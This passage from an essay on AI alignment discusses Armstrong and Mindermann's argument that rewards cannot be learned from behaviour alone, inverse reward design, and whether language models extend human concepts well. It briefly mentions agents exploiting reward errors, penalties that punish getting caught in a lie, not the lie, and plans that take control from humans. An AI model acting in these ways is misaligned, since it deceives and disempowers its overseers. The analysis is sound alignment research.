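A critic objected that the same argument would discredit physics. One can explain the history of the universe with an empty beginning and a law that lists the events that follow, yet scientists still trust simple theories. The critic also pointed out that the complexity of human biases doesn't make the natural explanation more complex than the policy. Biases help cause behaviour, so the shortest program for the behaviour may already include them. In that case, the natural pair's 500 extra bits could disappear, and the odd pairs would be slightly longer.

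This is a good objection to the part of the argument that Armstrong and Mindermann call a conjecture. Armstrong replied that physicists mainly need to predict events, whereas predicting someone's behaviour, even perfectly, would not reveal which of her actions were mistakes. He accepted that two bits of information would rule out the three odd pairs, but expected others almost as bad to replace them. Another commenter doubted that people have a reward in their heads at all, in which case there is no reason to expect the shortest program to contain the natural pair.

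The reversed pair is harder to dismiss. Even if the natural explanation were simpler by five bits, the odds that the teacher likes yellow balls would be only 32 to 1. Scientists can use either of two physical theories that differ by a double negation, because both make the same predictions, but an AI that picked the wrong sign for the teacher's reward would work against her.

Information from inside the brain might help. In a comment on a later post by Armstrong, the researcher Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the brain would be enough. He guessed that Armstrong would still want a function that turned the model into beliefs, preferences and biases. A brain model could probably rule out planners that work nothing like a brain, but someone would still have to decide whether a smoker's craving is a preference or a failure to act on one.

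The proof applies to a learner that assumes nothing about people except that simple explanations are more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair", because a few assumptions about what people want and how rational they are might be enough, given plenty of data. People must share assumptions like these to understand each other. But choosing them for a machine is difficult. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that most methods treat people as neutral about risk, which they often aren't. It also reports that researchers who learned the planner and the reward in separate steps had significant practical difficulties.

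Language models have an advantage here because they are trained on text in which people describe what they want and what they regret. Treating those descriptions as accurate is itself an assumption of this kind, though a sensible one.

### Other ways to specify a goal

Each of the main alternatives gives a system information that behaviour alone lacks, but leaves something for it to extend.

| Approach | What people provide | What the system still has to work out |
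|---|---|---|
| Written goal or constitution | Principles in words | What the words cover in new cases, and which principle comes first |
| Following instructions and accepting correction | One task at a time, and corrections | What counts as human control, and when to ask |
| Inverse reward design | A reward, and the setting it was written for | Which unfamiliar features matter, and how cautious to be |
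| Better reward functions | Rewards that can depend on the agent's thoughts | Which thoughts and situations the reward should cover |

Stating a goal in words works well if the listener already understands a great deal. In Armstrong's example, Frodo can follow the instruction to throw the ring into Mount Doom without being told not to rename his house "Mount Doom" and use the fireplace. But one instruction can be read as several different goals. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, points out that an AI told to fetch coffee could follow the literal command, make the coffee the way the person likes it, suggest tea if coffee would be unhealthy, or act in the person's best interests whatever the command. Developers can use a written constitution, a document describing the values and conduct they want, to specify which of these they prefer, but it cannot settle in advance every case where helpfulness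 conflicts with a person's health.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) calls for richer descriptions of values and norms, including how they might change as people grow and reflect. Its example is a platform that turns a user's wish for meaningful connection into "daily active users". A better description could prevent that mistake, but even a full record of how someone's values have changed would not determine how they should change next.

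Training an AI to follow instructions and accept correction needs less foresight, because people can specify one task at a time and intervene when something goes wrong. *Reward Function Design* includes a proposal for an AI that rates each plan by two concepts, such as "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control". The second concept applies to the whole plan, so a plan that took control from people and returned it later would score badly. The AI would still have to judge, for example, whether people remain in control if they approve every plan because the AI's explanations are so persuasive.

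*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted. The paper gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly while avoiding grass. She doesn't think of lava, so a robot that takes her reward literally may drive through it.

Their robot assumes only that Alice's reward leads to good behaviour in the setting she had in mind. Let $w^*$ be the true weights on features such as grass and lava, $\tilde w$ the weights she wrote, and $\tilde\phi$ the average amount of each feature the robot would encounter in her setting if it followed $\tilde w$. Then

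$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big),$$

where $\beta$ expresses how good Alice is at designing rewards. Her setting has no lava, so the lava entry in $\tilde\phi$ is zero and the true weight on lava drops out of the formula. Her reward tells the robot nothing about lava. Suppose the robot thinks each square of lava could be worth $-10$, 0 or 1. Crossing three squares might lose 30 points, while a detour loses 2, so a cautious robot takes the detour.

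In another of their examples, two sensors that always gave the same readings in training begin to differ on which squares are targets. The cautious robot goes to a square that both sensors identify as a target, much as the yellow-ball robot could fetch a distant yellow ball to satisfy two candidate goals.

The robot is equally cautious about good and bad surprises, so it might also avoid a newly paved road. To do better, it needs sensible beliefs about unfamiliar terrain before it sees Alice's reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, assumes only that the robot has such beliefs about the true reward and can roughly update them. Someone has to supply these prior beliefs, which determine what the robot does when the training setting provides no relevant information.

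*Reward Function Design* addresses a different weakness. It argues that if a reward depends only on visible behaviour, a penalty for lying is indistinguishable from a penalty for getting caught. It suggests rewards that also depend on what the agent is thinking, which is how it says human social instincts work. If a person's brain penalised only the sight of a spider, for example, she could avoid the penalty by closing her eyes. A more useful penalty would also respond to her belief that a spider is nearby, so the reward itself has to generalise from what she sees to what she believes.

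Such rewards carry their own risk, as Google's misdirected penalty showed. The essay also acknowledges a dilemma about how long to train. With too much training, an agent learns to exploit errors in its reward. If training stops early to avoid this, the agent has to extend partly formed desires. The essay also calls this problem concept extrapolation, and offers no solution to it.

For language models, written principles combined with correction are probably the most practical of these approaches, because the model's knowledge supplies much of what the principles leave out. Armstrong's critics disagree with him mainly about how much it can supply.

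### Do language models already extend concepts well enough?

The optimistic view is that language models learn human values along with everything else in human text. Their values should then carry over to new situations about as well as people's do, and they should become uncertain in roughly the situations where people would. Developers would only need to direct a model towards concepts it already has, which takes far less data than teaching those concepts from scratch. Ordinary use gives this view some support. Models often work out what people mean by requests that no developer foresaw, and these successes should count as evidence alongside the failures.

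This view leaves out a problem that appeared in the experiments with insecure code, where models had the right concept but did not always act on it. Language models make it much less likely that developers will have to build the ability to extend human concepts from scratch. But developers still have to make the right concept govern what the model does, and Armstrong's case for explicit generalisation is strongest on this point.

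Armstrong also claims, more boldly, that current language models lack "strong generalisation", the human ability to plan in new situations without losing track of what is going on. He thinks similar models will probably never develop it, which seems doubtful given how quickly they have improved. He says his programme does not depend on this claim, and that the work becomes more urgent if he is wrong.

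One of Armstrong's illustrations is a test based on a story about Plato, who defined man as a featherless biped. Diogenes responded by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong gave the model Claude 5 Fable a disguised version, in which a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow is not a real human because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener replies that the fellow fits the definition and that it would be wrong to exclude him. Armstrong asked the model who was right.

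Claude sided with the second listener. It recognised the resemblance to the story of Plato and Diogenes and suggested that the objector should have used a plucked bird, but it did not consider that the small, pale fellow might be one. Armstrong concludes that the model reasoned well about the description but did not check whether it fitted the situation.

The answer is an example of that mistake, but weak evidence of a general inability. Armstrong reports one answer to one prompt, so the model might make the mistake nearly always or only occasionally. He admits that the prompt was misleading and says that was the point. But "one of his fellows" strongly suggests a person, and many human readers would probably give Claude's answer, though he reports no human results for comparison. A more informative test would use many misleading descriptions alongside honest ones, give them to people as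 well as models, and record who asks for more detail. That test would still measure only how well a model questions a description, not what it would do with a real chicken or a real person.

### The cost in capabilities

Another objection, which Armstrong concedes, is that the research could make AI more powerful as well as safer. To extend "smiling" to "happy", an AI has to learn how smiles relate to hormones, brain activity and what people report about their feelings. The same skill would help it pursue almost any other goal in an unfamiliar setting. He expects work on making AI more powerful to do little for safety, because an AI built only to predict and control the world can drop a concept that stops being useful, as scientists dropped the idea of a vital force. An AI meant to prevent suffering has to keep the concept of suffering even if it no longer helps with prediction or control.

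One commenter doubted that the capability gains would be large. Armstrong thinks that if they are, it is better to do the work early, while models are weaker and easier to control. This is reasonable if the research produces alignment, but if it produces only the capability, doing it early makes the danger arrive sooner.

Armstrong also prefers a company to an academic project, because a company can keep dangerous results private and choose who receives them. An ethics board would own the intellectual property and could block its use. He acknowledges that the board's power would be "theoretical" if employees could move to another organisation and continue the work there.

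Secrecy would also make the research harder to check. A reader could find the remaining flaw in "Humans" because Armstrong's code was available, but outsiders cannot check ACE's proprietary algorithm this way.
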